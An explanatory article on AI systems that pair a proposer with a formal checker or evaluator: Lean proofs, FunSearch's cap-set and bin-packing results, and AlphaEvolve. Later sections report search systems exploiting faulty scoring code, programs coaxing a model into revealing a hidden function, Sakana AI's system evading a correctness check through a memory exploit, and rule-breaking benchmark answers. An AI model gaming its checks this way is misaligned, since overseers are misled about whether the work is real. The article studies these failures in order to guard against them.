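# Generator and formal-checker pipelines in machine mathematics and program search

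## How a proposer and a checker divide the work

Generator and formal-checker pipelines are AI systems that solve problems using two components. One, usually a neural network, produces candidate answers, which may be proofs, steps of proofs, geometric constructions or computer programs. The other is an ordinary program that tests each candidate by fixed rules and accepts or rejects it, regardless of how much confidence the first component assigns to it. Google DeepMind built several of the best-known of these systems, including FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, which search for programs, and AlphaGeometry and AlphaProof, which prove theorems.

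Language models can write fluent mathematics that is wrong, and they now write more mathematics than people can referee. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) gives figures for two computer-checked proofs. The proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took people about 20 work-years and ran to roughly 500,000 lines. The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Anthropic announced in September 2026 took AI 11 days and ran to 13 million lines, more than any referee will read.

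A much smaller example is finding two whole numbers, both greater than 1, whose product is 8,051. Finding them by hand takes a while, but checking a suggestion takes one multiplication. If a friend, or a language model that is mostly guessing, suggests 83 and 97, multiplying them gives 8,051 and confirms the answer. A suggestion of 81 and 99 would fail because their product is 8,019. The result of the check doesn't depend on how the numbers were found or how sure anyone was about them.

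The *proposer* here is whoever suggests the numbers, and the *checker* is the multiplication. Some checkers return more than a yes or no. An *evaluator*, for example, runs a candidate program and gives it a score that a search can try to improve, such as the number of points the program places on a grid under some rule.

A checker is *sound* if it never accepts a wrong candidate (a *false acceptance*) and *complete* if it accepts every right one. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that rejects everything is sound. A false acceptance is worse than a wrong rejection because it ends the search and an error is reported as a result, whereas the proposer can try again after a wrong rejection. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) make this point in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, using proof checkers as their example of a sound checker. They add that a checker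 could in principle reject every correct answer to some problem, but that it is unclear whether this happens in practice.

### Lean in outline

The proof checker that matters most for recent AI work is Lean, a programming language and proof assistant in which statements and proofs are both code. Mathematicians have built a shared library for it, Mathlib, which by Hales's count holds nearly 300,000 theorems, and a new proof can use any of them. A complete Lean theorem can be very short:

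```
theorem swap (p q : Prop) (both : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p := by
  constructor
  · exact both.right
  · exact both.left
```

Here is the proof in words. Let p and q be any two claims, and assume that p and q both hold; call this assumption "both". The goal is to prove "q and p", which has two parts. The first part, q, is the right half of "both", and the second part, p, is the left half.

Everything before `:=` is the *statement*. The lines after `by` are *tactics*, commands that build the proof. A *goal* is something still to be proved, together with the assumptions available for proving it. The tactic `constructor` replaces the goal "q and p" with two smaller goals, and each `exact` proves one of them. Swapping the last two lines would make Lean report an error, because a proof of p does not prove q.

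Someone writing a Lean proof can put `sorry` in place of a goal they cannot yet prove. Lean then treats the goal as settled so that work can continue, but the theorem remains unproved. According to *Validating a Lean Proof* in The Lean Language Reference, the editor shows blue check marks beside a theorem even when an earlier result it depends on contains a `sorry`. A separate command reveals the gap by listing every *axiom* behind a theorem, meaning every claim that Lean accepts without proof. Ordinary mathematics in Lean needs at most three axioms. The first treats logically equivalent claims as equal, the second makes related objects equal when they are grouped into classes, and the third allows an element to be chosen from any nonempty collection. A `sorry` appears on the list as an extra axiom, as does any assumption that a proposer has slipped in.

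The tactics do not have to be trustworthy. Each tactic is a program that searches for a piece of the proof and writes it down as a *proof term*, a full record of the inferences. The *kernel*, a small program at the core of Lean, then checks that record. A bug in a tactic can therefore waste time, but according to Lean's reference manual it does not threaten soundness. In *Lean*, lecture notes for a course on cryptography and machine learning, Freer and Subramanian (2026) put the main kernel at about 8,000 lines of C++ and compare the proof term to a cryptographic certificate. The proof term can come from any source, including a large, unreliable language model, because confidence in the result comes from the kernel's check.

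The *trusted base* is everything that must work correctly for an accepted result to be right. It includes the kernel, which can have faults, and the statement, since no kernel can check whether a theorem expresses what its author meant. It also includes protection against cheating. The Lean Language Reference groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with malicious ones and, for the highest-risk cases, recommends the tool Comparator. A person supplies the trusted statement, and Comparator builds the submitted proof in a sealed environment, confirms that it proves that statement, and runs it through the kernel again. This precaution is needed even when the model isn't trying to deceive anyone because, as Freer and Subramanian argue, a language model will find workarounds that make its code compile, whether or not they amount to a proof.

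### What a solver might know about itself

A solver might know whether the answer it has just given is right. It might know whether it is likely to solve a problem, and therefore whether to start, how long to continue and which unfinished attempt deserves more effort. It might also know what kind of system it is, for example a language model that was trained in a certain way and is currently being tested. A solver can easily have one of these kinds of knowledge without the others. A student can be good at catching her own mistakes but very bad at predicting her exam marks, and she doesn't need to know any neuroscience to do either.

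*Self-assessment* is a system's own estimate of whether its output is right or whether it is likely to succeed. *Situational awareness*, which worries safety researchers, is a system's knowledge of what it is and what circumstances it is in. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) explains that a model able to tell an evaluation from real use could behave well only during testing.

The review *AI Awareness* (2025) counts self-assessment as an aid to safety, because a model that recognises the limits of its knowledge can avoid spreading misinformation. It may be hard to have this ability without the situational awareness one would fear in a scheming model, though. *The Reasoning Trap* (2026) divides situational awareness into five levels, from a system's recognising that it is an AI up to "self modeling", and places the critical danger in the top two. The top level includes a system's understanding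 of the limitations of its own reasoning, which one would want in a careful mathematician.

This has led to interest in systems that are capable but restricted. In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger (2020) analyses "STEM AI", a system that works on science and engineering inside a sandbox and learns little about people, which ought to make it bad at deceiving them. Steven Byrnes went further in *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle*, proposing a question-answering system whose model of the world contains no concept of "me". A commenter accepted that such a system would probably be safe but objected that nobody knows how to build it. Its usefulness might also be limited, because a system has to find the gaps in its knowledge to learn anything difficult, and it is not obvious how to let it model those gaps and nothing else about itself.

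A formal checker can avoid part of this problem by catching errors that the solver would otherwise have to catch itself. But it directly establishes only whether a given answer is right. A system that must ration its effort still has to estimate whether an attempt will succeed before making it. Adding a checker also doesn't remove the proposer's information about what it is, so a general-purpose language model that writes Lean still has everything it has learned about language models.

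### What a few false acceptances cost

On easy problems, a fallible judge with low error rates may do nearly as well as a sound checker, but when few candidates are right, most of those it accepts can be wrong. Suppose a proposer generates 10,000 candidates, of which 100 are right. A judge, perhaps another language model, accepts 90% of the right candidates and 5% of the wrong ones. It passes 90 right candidates and 495 wrong ones, so only about 15% of the candidates it accepts are right.

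On a harder problem, only one of the 10,000 candidates (0.01%) might be right. The judge will probably pass it along with about 500 wrong ones, so about 0.2% of what passes is right. Everything a sound checker passes is right on both problems. On the harder one it may accept only one candidate or none, but an empty result doesn't mislead anyone.

In general, let *p* be the share of candidates that are right, *a* the share of right candidates that the judge accepts, and *f* the share of wrong candidates that it accepts. The share of accepted candidates that are right is then

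$$\frac{pa}{pa + (1-p)f}.$$

When *f* is zero, the result is 1 for any *p*, as long as something passes. When *f* is above zero, the result depends on the size of *f* relative to *p*. Suppose 99% of accepted answers must be right, and the judge accepts 90% of right candidates. If 1% of candidates are right, the judge can accept at most about one in 11,000 wrong candidates. If right candidates are a hundred times rarer, at 0.01%, the limit is also about a hundred times lower, at one in 1.1 million.

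Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, use the same formula, simplified by assuming that the judge accepts every right answer, and test its prediction. They had a small model, Qwen3-8B, write up to eight solutions to each mathematics problem and accepted a solution if its final answer matched the known one. Mathematics PhDs then reread 100 accepted solutions from each of three groups of problems, without knowing which group a solution came from. The readers found 28% of the accepted solutions wrong for problems where one had turned up within two attempts, 35% where it took three or four, and 49% where it took five to eight. This rise is in the direction the formula predicts. Matching the final answer is a weak test because it accepts solutions that reach the right answer by bad reasoning, so these percentages can't be assumed to hold for other judges.

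Stroebl and colleagues found much the same in programming. They drew at least 200 programs per task from models of varying strength, accepted those that passed a benchmark's standard tests, and ran the accepted programs through a far more thorough set. Accepted programs from weaker models failed the thorough tests more often. Drawing more samples does not fix this, because every newly accepted program carries the same risk, so a weak model with unlimited attempts can remain less accurate than a strong model on its first try. When Stroebl and colleagues also applied a penalty for each faulty program that got through, the best number of attempts was often below ten, and for some weak models it was zero.

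If anything, the calculation overstates the judge's reliability, because it keeps *f* fixed. A proposer trained on a fallible judge's verdicts may learn to produce specifically the wrong answers that the judge accepts.

### Hard to find, cheap to check

Dividing the work between a proposer and a checker is useful only if a sound check exists and takes much less computation than the search. Problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check have a *generator–verifier gap*. Factoring 8,051 is a toy example. *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (Wang, Motwani and colleagues, 2026) introduces HorizonMath, a benchmark of 113 such problems, most of them unsolved, with a program to check the answers to each.

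Research on language models uses a near-identical term, "generation–verification gap", with a different meaning. It usually refers to how much better a model is at judging answers than at producing them, and *Mind the Gap* (2024) defines it for a particular pair of generator and verifier.

In *Hard2Verify* (2025), models checked the steps of their own solutions correctly more often than they had written them correctly. But a model that judges better than it produces can still be far from a sound checker. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained models on invented facts and then on changed versions of them. The models gave the new answer when asked an open question, but when asked to verify, they confirmed both the new answer and the old one.

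Many of the HorizonMath problems that a program can check conclusively ask the solver to produce a specific mathematical object. One type asks for a Hadamard matrix, a square grid of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places, of a size for which nobody has found one. Years of effort can fail to find a large one, but a program can check a candidate by comparing every pair of rows. Other HorizonMath problems ask for an exact formula for a number known only as a decimal, and the check for these is weaker. The program accepts a formula that agrees with the reference value to 20 digits, or to as many as are available, and a language model screens out forbidden shortcuts. Wang and colleagues therefore treat an accepted formula as a high-confidence conjecture until someone proves it.

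The Hadamard conjecture is the general statement that a suitable grid exists for every size divisible by four. Finding a new grid settles one size and leaves infinitely many open, and a failed search does not show that no grid exists. A single object can decide such a statement only by disproving it, and no list of confirming examples, however long, can prove it. The Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when a polynomial map can be undone by another polynomial map, was disproved in July 2026 after Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, found an explicit counterexample in three dimensions. Confirming such a counterexample requires computing a determinant and verifying that two different inputs give the same output.

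Most open problems ask for a proof of a general statement, and so, as Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, point out, they do not fit a format that calls for an exhibited object. Formal proof gets round this by making the proof itself the object. A Lean proof of a claim about infinitely many cases is still a finite piece of code, and the kernel can check it without looking at the cases one by one. Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark, published in September 2026, consists of 68 open conjectures from the collection of problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, each stated in Lean. A system may prove either the conjecture or its negation, so a false conjecture is still a fair task. (One that Lean's axioms can neither prove nor refute would not be.)

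Finding a proof remained hard even though checking one takes little compute. Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI models $300 per problem; OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 3% and the other four scored zero. Those scores may understate the models' mathematical ability, because a Lean proof requires more than a good argument. If the argument relies on a standard theorem that Mathlib lacks, the model must also prove that theorem in Lean, which can take more work than proving the new result.

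## FunSearch: programs scored by an evaluator

FunSearch, which Google DeepMind announced in December 2023, was the first widely noticed system to get new mathematics from a language model by running everything the model proposed through an evaluator. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) presented it in the *Nature* paper *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*. The name is short for "searching in the function space", because the system looks for a short program that builds a mathematical object rather than for the object itself. Its best-known results concern cap sets, which are easy to check by hand when they are small.

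### Cap sets on a small grid

In the grid of nine points (x, y) whose coordinates are 0, 1 or 2, a *cap set* is a collection of points in which no three different ones add up to (0,0). Each coordinate is added separately modulo 3, so only the remainder after division by 3 counts. Geometrically, no three points in a cap set lie on a line, if a line that leaves one edge of the grid re-enters at the opposite edge.

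The points (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) contain four triples:

| Three points | Sum modulo 3 |
|---|---|
| (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) | (1,1) |
| (0,0), (0,1), (1,1) | (1,2) |
| (0,0), (1,0), (1,1) | (2,1) |
| (0,1), (1,0), (1,1) | (2,2) |

No sum is (0,0), so the four points form a cap set. Adding any of the other five points would produce a set that is not a cap set. For example, (2,2) fails because (0,0), (1,1) and (2,2) add up to (3,3), which is (0,0) modulo 3.

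The cap set problem asks how large such a collection can be when points have *n* coordinates instead of two. Mathematicians know the exact answer only up to *n* = 6. With eight coordinates there are 6,561 points, and about 10<sup>779</sup> ways to choose 512 of them, according to *X-evolve* (2025), which describes a later search system. Davis (2024) reports in *Using a large language model to generate program mutations* that the largest known cap set in eight dimensions before FunSearch had 496 points.

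### The search loop

A person first writes a program with one function left open. For cap sets, the fixed part, or *skeleton*, goes through the points in the order set by the open function, `priority`, and adds each one unless it would complete a line with two points already in the set. The first version of `priority` returns 0 for every point, so all the points tie and the skeleton takes them in dictionary order. This produces the four points above in two dimensions, and the 256 points whose coordinates are all 0 or 1 in eight dimensions.

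The evaluator runs the completed program. In eight dimensions, it computes a priority for each of the 6,561 points and adds the highest-ranked point to the set. After each addition, it pairs the new point with every earlier member of the set and removes the one point that would complete a line with each pair. It then adds the highest-ranked remaining point, and repeats until no points are left. The score is the size of the set.

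A bad `priority` function can produce a small cap set but never an invalid one, because the skeleton excludes points that would make the set invalid. If the skeleton has no bugs, a score of 512 means that a cap set of 512 points exists. A few lines of independent code can confirm this by checking all 130,816 pairs of points. FunSearch does not check whether 512 is the maximum.

The proposer was Codey, a code-writing model built on Google's PaLM 2. Its weights stayed frozen, so it learned nothing from one proposal to the next except through its prompts. Each prompt contained two earlier functions, with the lower-scoring one first, and then the header of a third:

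```
def priority_v0(el, n):
    (body of the lower-scoring function)

def priority_v1(el, n):
    (body of the higher-scoring function)

def priority_v2(el, n):
```

The model wrote the missing function body. According to the supplement to Romera-Paredes and colleagues' paper, each program for the cap set problem had 30 seconds and 2 GB of memory. The evaluator discarded programs that crashed, exceeded these limits or returned invalid output, and sent the rest to a database with their scores.

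The database had ten *islands*, separate populations of programs that evolved independently. To build a prompt, the system picked an island at random and then chose two programs from it. It grouped programs with identical scores and picked a group with probability proportional to

$$e^{s/T},$$

where *s* is the group's score and *T* is a "temperature" of at most 0.1. On the cap set problem, a lead of a single point multiplies the probability by at least *e*<sup>10</sup>, or about 22,000. Within a group, shorter programs were more likely to be chosen. Such strong favouritism can trap a population around one mediocre idea, which is why there were several islands. Every four hours the system wiped the five islands with the lowest best scores and restarted each from the best program on a surviving island.

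The prompts contained no scores and no questions about whether the model's function was correct or likely to score well. The order of the two functions in a prompt implied that the second was better, and the model could extend any pattern it found between them. The model had no information about how often it failed, because failed programs never reached the database. FunSearch used the selection formula and the four-hour reset, rather than the model, to choose which approaches to continue, based on the scores programs had already received.

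### The results on cap sets

FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions, 16 more than the previous record. Romera-Paredes and colleagues report that runs used on the order of a million samples and that only four of 140 runs reached 512. At that rate, five runs would have had about a 13% chance of reaching 512 at least once.

Mathematicians care more about how fast the largest cap set grows with the number of dimensions, *n*. Its size is roughly *C*<sup>n</sup> for some constant *C*. The 0-and-1 construction shows that *C* is at least 2, and the best upper bound is 2.756. *New Lower Bounds for Cap Sets* (Tyrrell, 2022) had raised the lower bound from 2.2174 to 2.2180, the first improvement in nearly two decades. The method relied on *admissible sets*, collections of vectors that specify how to combine small cap sets into large ones.

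Using the same kind of skeleton, FunSearch searched for admissible sets and raised the bound to 2.2184. The researchers then read the winning program and noticed that it treated the 12 coordinates as four groups of three. Rotating the coordinates within any group left the admissible set unchanged. They rewrote the skeleton to search only for sets with this symmetry. This made the search space much smaller, so FunSearch could find larger sets, which raised the bound to 2.2202.

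Of the 0.0022 gain, 0.0018 came after people changed the search. The evaluator verified each new set but could not identify the symmetry as worth pursuing.

### Which parts of the system mattered

In the supplement, Romera-Paredes and colleagues removed parts of FunSearch one at a time and measured how well each version built a particular admissible set of 3,003 vectors. The full system succeeded in two of five runs, and a version that put one earlier program in the prompt instead of two succeeded in one of five. No run succeeded without the skeleton, with a single island, or when the system sampled repeatedly from the starting prompt instead of evolving programs. With only five runs per version, the difference between two successes and one is weak evidence, but the full system also produced the largest sets on average, and removing the skeleton or the evolution hurt performance most.

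The choice of language model mattered less. StarCoder, an open model with 15 billion parameters, never found the full set but still beat the earlier bound on *C*. Random edits did much worse. The researchers replaced the model with hand-designed mutations that inserted, deleted or changed operations in the code, and after more than 50 million programs the best result was still 240 vectors short. Codey probably did better because it was more likely to produce sensible code.

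The researchers estimated that an experiment of two million samples with StarCoder would cost $800 to $1,400 on rented machines. Most of the improvement came early. In the best run, according to figures Davis obtained from the team, the starting function fell 1,161 vectors short of the target. The shortfall was 468 after 840 calls to the model and 75 after 88,548 calls. Closing it took another 1.6 million calls.

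### Why search for programs

The largest admissible set that FunSearch found contains 237,984 vectors, but the function that generates it is about 20 lines long. A search that changes vectors one at a time has to get each of them right, whereas changing one line of a program can rearrange the whole set while keeping its regularities. Searching over programs therefore suits problems whose best solutions are highly structured.

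The supplement compares FunSearch with a SAT solver, a standard tool for finding values that satisfy a list of logical constraints. Even with hand-designed constraints, the solver succeeded only on admissible sets with up to 11 coordinates. FunSearch completed one with 12 coordinates unaided and one with 15 after the researchers imposed the symmetry.

Romera-Paredes and colleagues suggest that the method works because it favours solutions with short descriptions. Davis objects that a program that tries every possible cap set is also short, and would find the true maximum given enough time. So brevity can't be the whole explanation. The programs also had to run within the time limit and fit a skeleton that people had chosen well.

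Programs are also easier to learn from than lists of vectors. The program for the 512-point cap set generated the 128 points that contain no zeros first, and its code compared coordinates at mirrored positions. The researchers used both clues to work out an explicit description of the set as four families of 128 points.

"Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models" sets out three conditions for a suitable problem: an efficient evaluator, a score that registers partial improvement, and a skeleton with one part that can be evolved separately. According to the paper, theorem proving fails the second condition because it is unclear how to give useful partial credit to an unfinished proof. A problem can therefore be unsuitable for FunSearch even if its solutions are much easier to check than to find.

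### Bin packing and untested cases

FunSearch was also tried on a practical problem, *online bin packing*, in which items of different sizes arrive one at a time and must go into as few equal-sized bins as possible. The usual rule, *best fit*, puts each item into the fullest bin that can hold it. In FunSearch, the open function scores the available bins, and the evaluator counts how many bins the resulting rule uses on sample problems.

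One set of tests used bins of capacity 150 and items between 20 and 100. If an item of size 50 arrives when one bin has 69 units left and another has 80, best fit puts it in the first, leaving a gap of 19 that no item can fill. FunSearch's best rule for these tests uses a bin if the fit is very tight, but otherwise tends to leave a larger gap. It therefore puts the item in the second bin, leaving 30 units, enough for another item.

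The results below are percentages of bins used beyond a theoretical minimum. The Weibull tests draw item sizes from a roughly bell-shaped distribution.

| Test problems | Best fit | FunSearch |
|---|---|---|
| Sizes 20–100, 120 items | 5.81% | 5.30% |
| Sizes 20–100, 1,000 items | 4.94% | 2.47% |
| Weibull sizes, 5,000 items | 3.98% | 0.68% |
| Weibull sizes, 100,000 items | 3.79% | 0.03% |

All ten repeated runs on Weibull sizes beat best fit. These scores are accurate measurements, but they are weak evidence about bin packing in general. The cap set claim is only that a 512-point set exists, whereas a packing rule is useful only if it also works on problems the evaluator never ran.

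In *Beyond the Hype*, Sim, Renau and Hart (2025) tested three FunSearch rules on 6,064 problems from 12 datasets. Best fit came first overall, and the rule FunSearch had evolved for sizes between 20 and 100 came second. The Weibull rule came last on every dataset, including one that used a Weibull distribution with different parameters.

Herrmann and Pallez (2025), in *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem*, disputed the claim that FunSearch's programs are easy to interpret. They could understand the rule for item sizes between 20 and 100 by reading it, but they needed experiments to work out what the rule for Weibull-distributed sizes did. Both rules used roughly the same idea, which they rewrote as a simpler rule with two adjustable thresholds. After tuning, the simpler rule used slightly fewer bins than FunSearch's rules on the distributions for which FunSearch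 had evolved them. They acknowledged that knowing that best fit could be beaten may have helped them. They also found no earlier research on these distributions, which weakens the claim that FunSearch had made progress on an established open problem.

### Davis's criticism

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, reviewed FunSearch in January 2024 and thought the excitement about it was unwarranted. He argued that its contribution to mathematics was not unusually large, that it applied to a very limited class of problems, and that the language model's part in it was shallow. He considered the discovery of the symmetry the most interesting episode and gave nearly all the credit for it to Jordan Ellenberg, the mathematician on the team. Davis also said he had no expertise in the mathematics.

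Later work mostly supports a modest assessment of FunSearch's mathematical results. FunSearch closed about 0.4% of the gap between the lower and upper bounds on *C*, and *X-evolve* has since raised the lower bound only from 2.2202 to 2.2203. The eight-dimensional record has lasted, though, and *Large caps in $\mathbb{F}_3^9$ and $\mathbb{F}_3^{11}$* (Holden, 2026) still lists 512 as the best known size. The paper also constructs a nine-dimensional cap set of 1,104 points, up from 1,082. Two of its three layers are FunSearch's cap set in different coordinates. Holden built these layers from cap sets that mathematicians already knew, which gives FunSearch's cap set a conventional explanation and suggests that people could have found it without FunSearch.

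The charge of shallowness is partly mistaken. Davis writes that the model is never told which problem it is working on, but the cap set `priority` function begins with a comment explaining that it ranks elements to add to a cap set. The rest of the skeleton was missing from the prompt, however, and Romera-Paredes and colleagues themselves doubt that the model used much context about the problem. *Bruhat intervals that are large hypercubes* (2026) reports a similar experience using FunSearch to look for pairs of permutations, with roughly $10 spent on calls to a Mistral model and no improvement from larger models. Even if the model's understanding was shallow, that does not make the cap set results less reliable.

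*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) examines how much evolutionary search contributes. It compares ShinkaEvolve, a more recent evolutionary system, with a simple method that showed the model a random selection of earlier working programs. With a budget of $20 per problem, the simple method matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six of nine mathematical problems. On one problem, where lower numbers are better, searching had improved the known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. After the researchers reformulated the problem, every method reached 0.3482. This fits the history of the cap set bound, where most of the gain followed a human change to the search. The comparison used much stronger models than Codey, so it does not show that FunSearch could have done without evolution in 2023.

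Davis was right that FunSearch needs a special kind of problem, and the original paper said much the same. But Davis's review also called it one of the "most niche and least promising" ways to apply AI to mathematics, and later work counts against that judgment. Google DeepMind used the method in programming contests that reward the best approximate solution. People wrote the main program, and a language model evolved the function that steered it. Fawzi and Romera Paredes (2023) say in a later update to *FunSearch* that the results could beat those of the top percentile of competitors. Google DeepMind also built a successor, AlphaEvolve, which applied the same combination of language model and evaluator to a much wider range of problems.

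## AlphaEvolve: what happens when the evaluator has faults

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, keeps FunSearch's loop of writing, running and scoring programs but works on a larger scale. FunSearch rewrites one function inside a skeleton that a person has fixed, whereas AlphaEvolve can edit a whole file of code. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, reproduce a comparison from Google DeepMind's white paper on the system. The main differences are these:

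| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Code it edits | One function, up to 10–20 lines of Python | A whole file, up to hundreds of lines, in any language |
| Time to score a program | At most 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, on many processors at once |
| Model samples per problem | Millions | Thousands |
| Language model | Small; larger ones did not help | Stronger ones help |
| Prompt | Earlier programs only | Earlier programs, background and feedback |
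| Scores | One | Several at once |

A user can also have a second language model grade qualities that are hard to express in code, such as a program's simplicity, and count those grades towards the score. Part of the evaluation then depends on that model's judgement, which can be wrong.

Otherwise the proposer's opinion of its own work has no effect on the score. One test was a classic puzzle about stacking blocks as far as possible over the edge of a table. The model wrote that its analysis confirmed the program met every constraint. The model was right, but the score came only from running the program.

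### What AlphaEvolve found

The best-known result in the white paper is a method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices, or square grids of numbers. The schoolbook method takes 64 multiplications of individual entries. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed how to multiply 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying his method at two levels multiplies 4×4 matrices with 7 × 7 = 49. AlphaEvolve found a method for matrices of complex numbers that needs 48. Anyone can confirm that it works for all such matrices, not just a tested sample, by expanding the formulas and comparing each entry with the definition of the product.

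Georgiev and Gómez-Serrano then tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems with Terence Tao and Adam Zsolt Wagner. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), it slightly improved on the best known result for 23 problems, matched it for 36 and fell short on the other eight.

For most of these problems, the team asked for a program that searches for a good object rather than one that writes it down directly. Each program had a fixed time, say 100 seconds, to improve on the best object found so far, and was scored on the quality of what it found. One slow call to a language model could therefore start a search through millions of candidates with little compute. AlphaEvolve used this method to place 112 points on a 64×64 grid with no three forming an isosceles triangle. Earlier researchers had reached 110 and guessed that 112 was possible, but had failed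 to find it in months of trying.

Some of AlphaEvolve's records have been beaten. It raised the lower bound for one constant about sums and differences of sets of whole numbers from 1.1447 to 1.1584, and mathematicians using more traditional methods soon raised it to 1.1731. Google DeepMind (2026) has since reported that AlphaEvolve helped solve Erdős problems and improved lower bounds for Ramsey numbers and the travelling salesman problem.

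Georgiev and colleagues got much better results when an expert wrote the prompt. In one experiment, they asked AlphaEvolve for small Nikodym sets, a type of point set in a finite grid, and it stalled well short of the best known size. When they ran it again, adding to the prompt only that sets of that size existed, it improved immediately and eventually found several of them. An evaluator can rank two candidates, but its scores don't show how much better a third could be, and here people supplied that estimate.

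### How a search exploits its own score

A search that maximises a score will also find errors in the scoring code. Georgiev and colleagues call this a "cheating phenomenon", although it requires no intent to deceive. If an error gives a worthless program a high score, the system selects that program and builds on it as it would any other high-scoring program.

AlphaEvolve exploited a fault in the evaluator on the first problem the team tried, which asked for a function that makes a certain integral large. AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and the evaluator estimated the integral by sampling the function at a limited number of points. Such an estimate is accurate only if the function behaves reasonably between those points. AlphaEvolve always ended up with a wildly irregular function that didn't, and that got an impossibly high score. The team says it would now allow only step functions,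 which are constant on each of a fixed number of equal intervals. The integrals then become finite sums, so the evaluator misses nothing between sample points.

Another fault, unrelated to numerical error, appeared in a problem about graphs, which are sets of points with some pairs joined by edges. A graph's edge density is the share of possible edges that are present, and its triangle density is the share of possible triangles that are present. The task was to find the lowest triangle density at each edge density. AlphaEvolve had to supply 100 graphs. The evaluator plotted their densities, joined neighbouring points on the plot with straight lines and measured the area underneath, with a smaller area counting as better.

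The true curve of minimum triangle density bulges upwards between certain points, so a straight line between those points falls below it and describes graphs that cannot exist. At an edge density of 1/2 the minimum is 0, and at 2/3 it is 2/9. A straight line between those points gives 0.111 at the halfway density of 7/12, but the true minimum there is about 0.119. AlphaEvolve spaced its graphs so that the lines cut off as much of the bulge as possible. The densities of its graphs were all correct, but the area under the lines came out smaller than the theoretical optimum.

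The repair used a fact about graphs. Removing edges never creates a triangle, and adding one edge to a graph with *n* points creates at most *n* − 2. So if some graph has edge density ρ<sub>0</sub> and triangle density *t*<sub>0</sub>, the minimum *C* at any other density ρ satisfies

$$C(\rho) \le t_0 \ \text{ if } \rho \le \rho_0, \qquad C(\rho) \le t_0 + 3(\rho - \rho_0) \ \text{ if } \rho \ge \rho_0.$$

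The new evaluator gave credit only for these guaranteed bounds. With only the two graphs above, its estimate of the minimum at 7/12 would be no lower than 0.222, which is far too high, but AlphaEvolve couldn't lower it with a trick. Adding more graphs brings the estimate down towards the true value, and AlphaEvolve then converged on the right curve. The team had noticed the fault in the earlier evaluator because mathematicians already knew the answer, but on an open problem its score could have been mistaken for a discovery.

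Other repairs ruled out degenerate shapes. One problem asks how many infinitely long cylinders of equal radius can all touch one another. Nearly parallel cylinders would have let a search exploit rounding errors, so the team required every contact to lie inside a box of fixed size. In a problem about distances between the corners of a polygon, they made the penalty grow as the shortest side shrank, so that programs could not gain by pushing corners almost together.

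The least reliable evaluator contained a language model. In a guessing game, programs had to identify a hidden mathematical function and could pay to ask simple questions of a cheap model that knew it. The model had instructions not to reveal the function, but the programs evolved to ask questions that made it do so. The team stopped this by restricting the model to "yes" and "no", but its answers were often wrong, so the scores remained noisy. The game is also a rare case in which self-assessment helped AlphaEvolve's programs. A game ended after five wrong guesses, so a program did better if it guessed only when it had strong evidence.

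An unexpected score can come from a mistake in the researchers' assumptions, even when the evaluator is correct. For one inequality about polynomials, the team thought they knew exactly which pairs of constants made it true, and they asked AlphaEvolve to find counterexamples for every other pair. It couldn't find them for some pairs. The evaluator was correct, but the team had overlooked a consequence of the condition that the polynomial's roots add up to zero. They conjectured two sharper inequalities, which another mathematician later proved.

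The work needed to build a good evaluator seems to vary a lot. Georgiev and colleagues usually set up a problem in a few hours or less. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve, describes experts who spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and scoring rules that led the system to valid solutions.

### Sakana AI's faulty speed test

Faulty scores also affect practical programming. In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which combined language models with evolutionary search to write *CUDA kernels*, programs that run on Nvidia's graphics chips. These are unrelated to the kernel of a proof assistant. The company claimed the generated kernels ran 10 to 100 times faster than ordinary code in PyTorch, a standard machine learning toolkit.

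Outsiders who tested the programs could not reproduce the gains. One user measured a threefold slowdown, according to Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model training*. In a statement quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), Sakana AI then acknowledged that the system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code, which let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases.

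An evaluator for this task has to check that the output is correct and measure how long the program takes. If a program can evade the correctness test, the timing test rewards it for doing less work. The fuller statement in Scrapbox's *AI CUDA Engineer* says the system could also find other exploits. The company apologised, made its correctness and timing tests more robust, and said it would revise the paper and its results.

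Sakana AI's evaluator had a correctness test, but a candidate program could interfere with it. The usual protection is to run the candidate in a separate environment that can't reach the evaluator's memory or files, as Comparator does for Lean proofs. Isolation wouldn't have helped with the triangle problem, where the evaluator ran as written but computed the wrong quantity.

### Benchmarks with custom checkers

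The same difficulties arise when researchers write evaluators for many open problems at once. For example, a model could pass HorizonMath's 20-digit test for exact formulas without finding a formula, by having its code calculate the decimal numerically. A language model therefore also screens the answers.

Wang and colleagues report that GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's coding tool Codex, solved 10 of the 113 problems. It gave another 50 answers that matched numerically but broke the rules, so without the screen it would have scored 60. They acknowledge that because the screen is a language model, it can miss a subtle loophole or reject a legitimate answer.

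Even an answer that follows the rules may be wrong, because numbers can agree to many digits without being equal. For instance, *e*<sup>π√163</sup> differs from the whole number 262,537,412,640,768,744 by less than a trillionth, so the two agree when rounded to 29 significant digits. Such coincidences are rare, so a 20-digit match is still good evidence that two numbers are equal.

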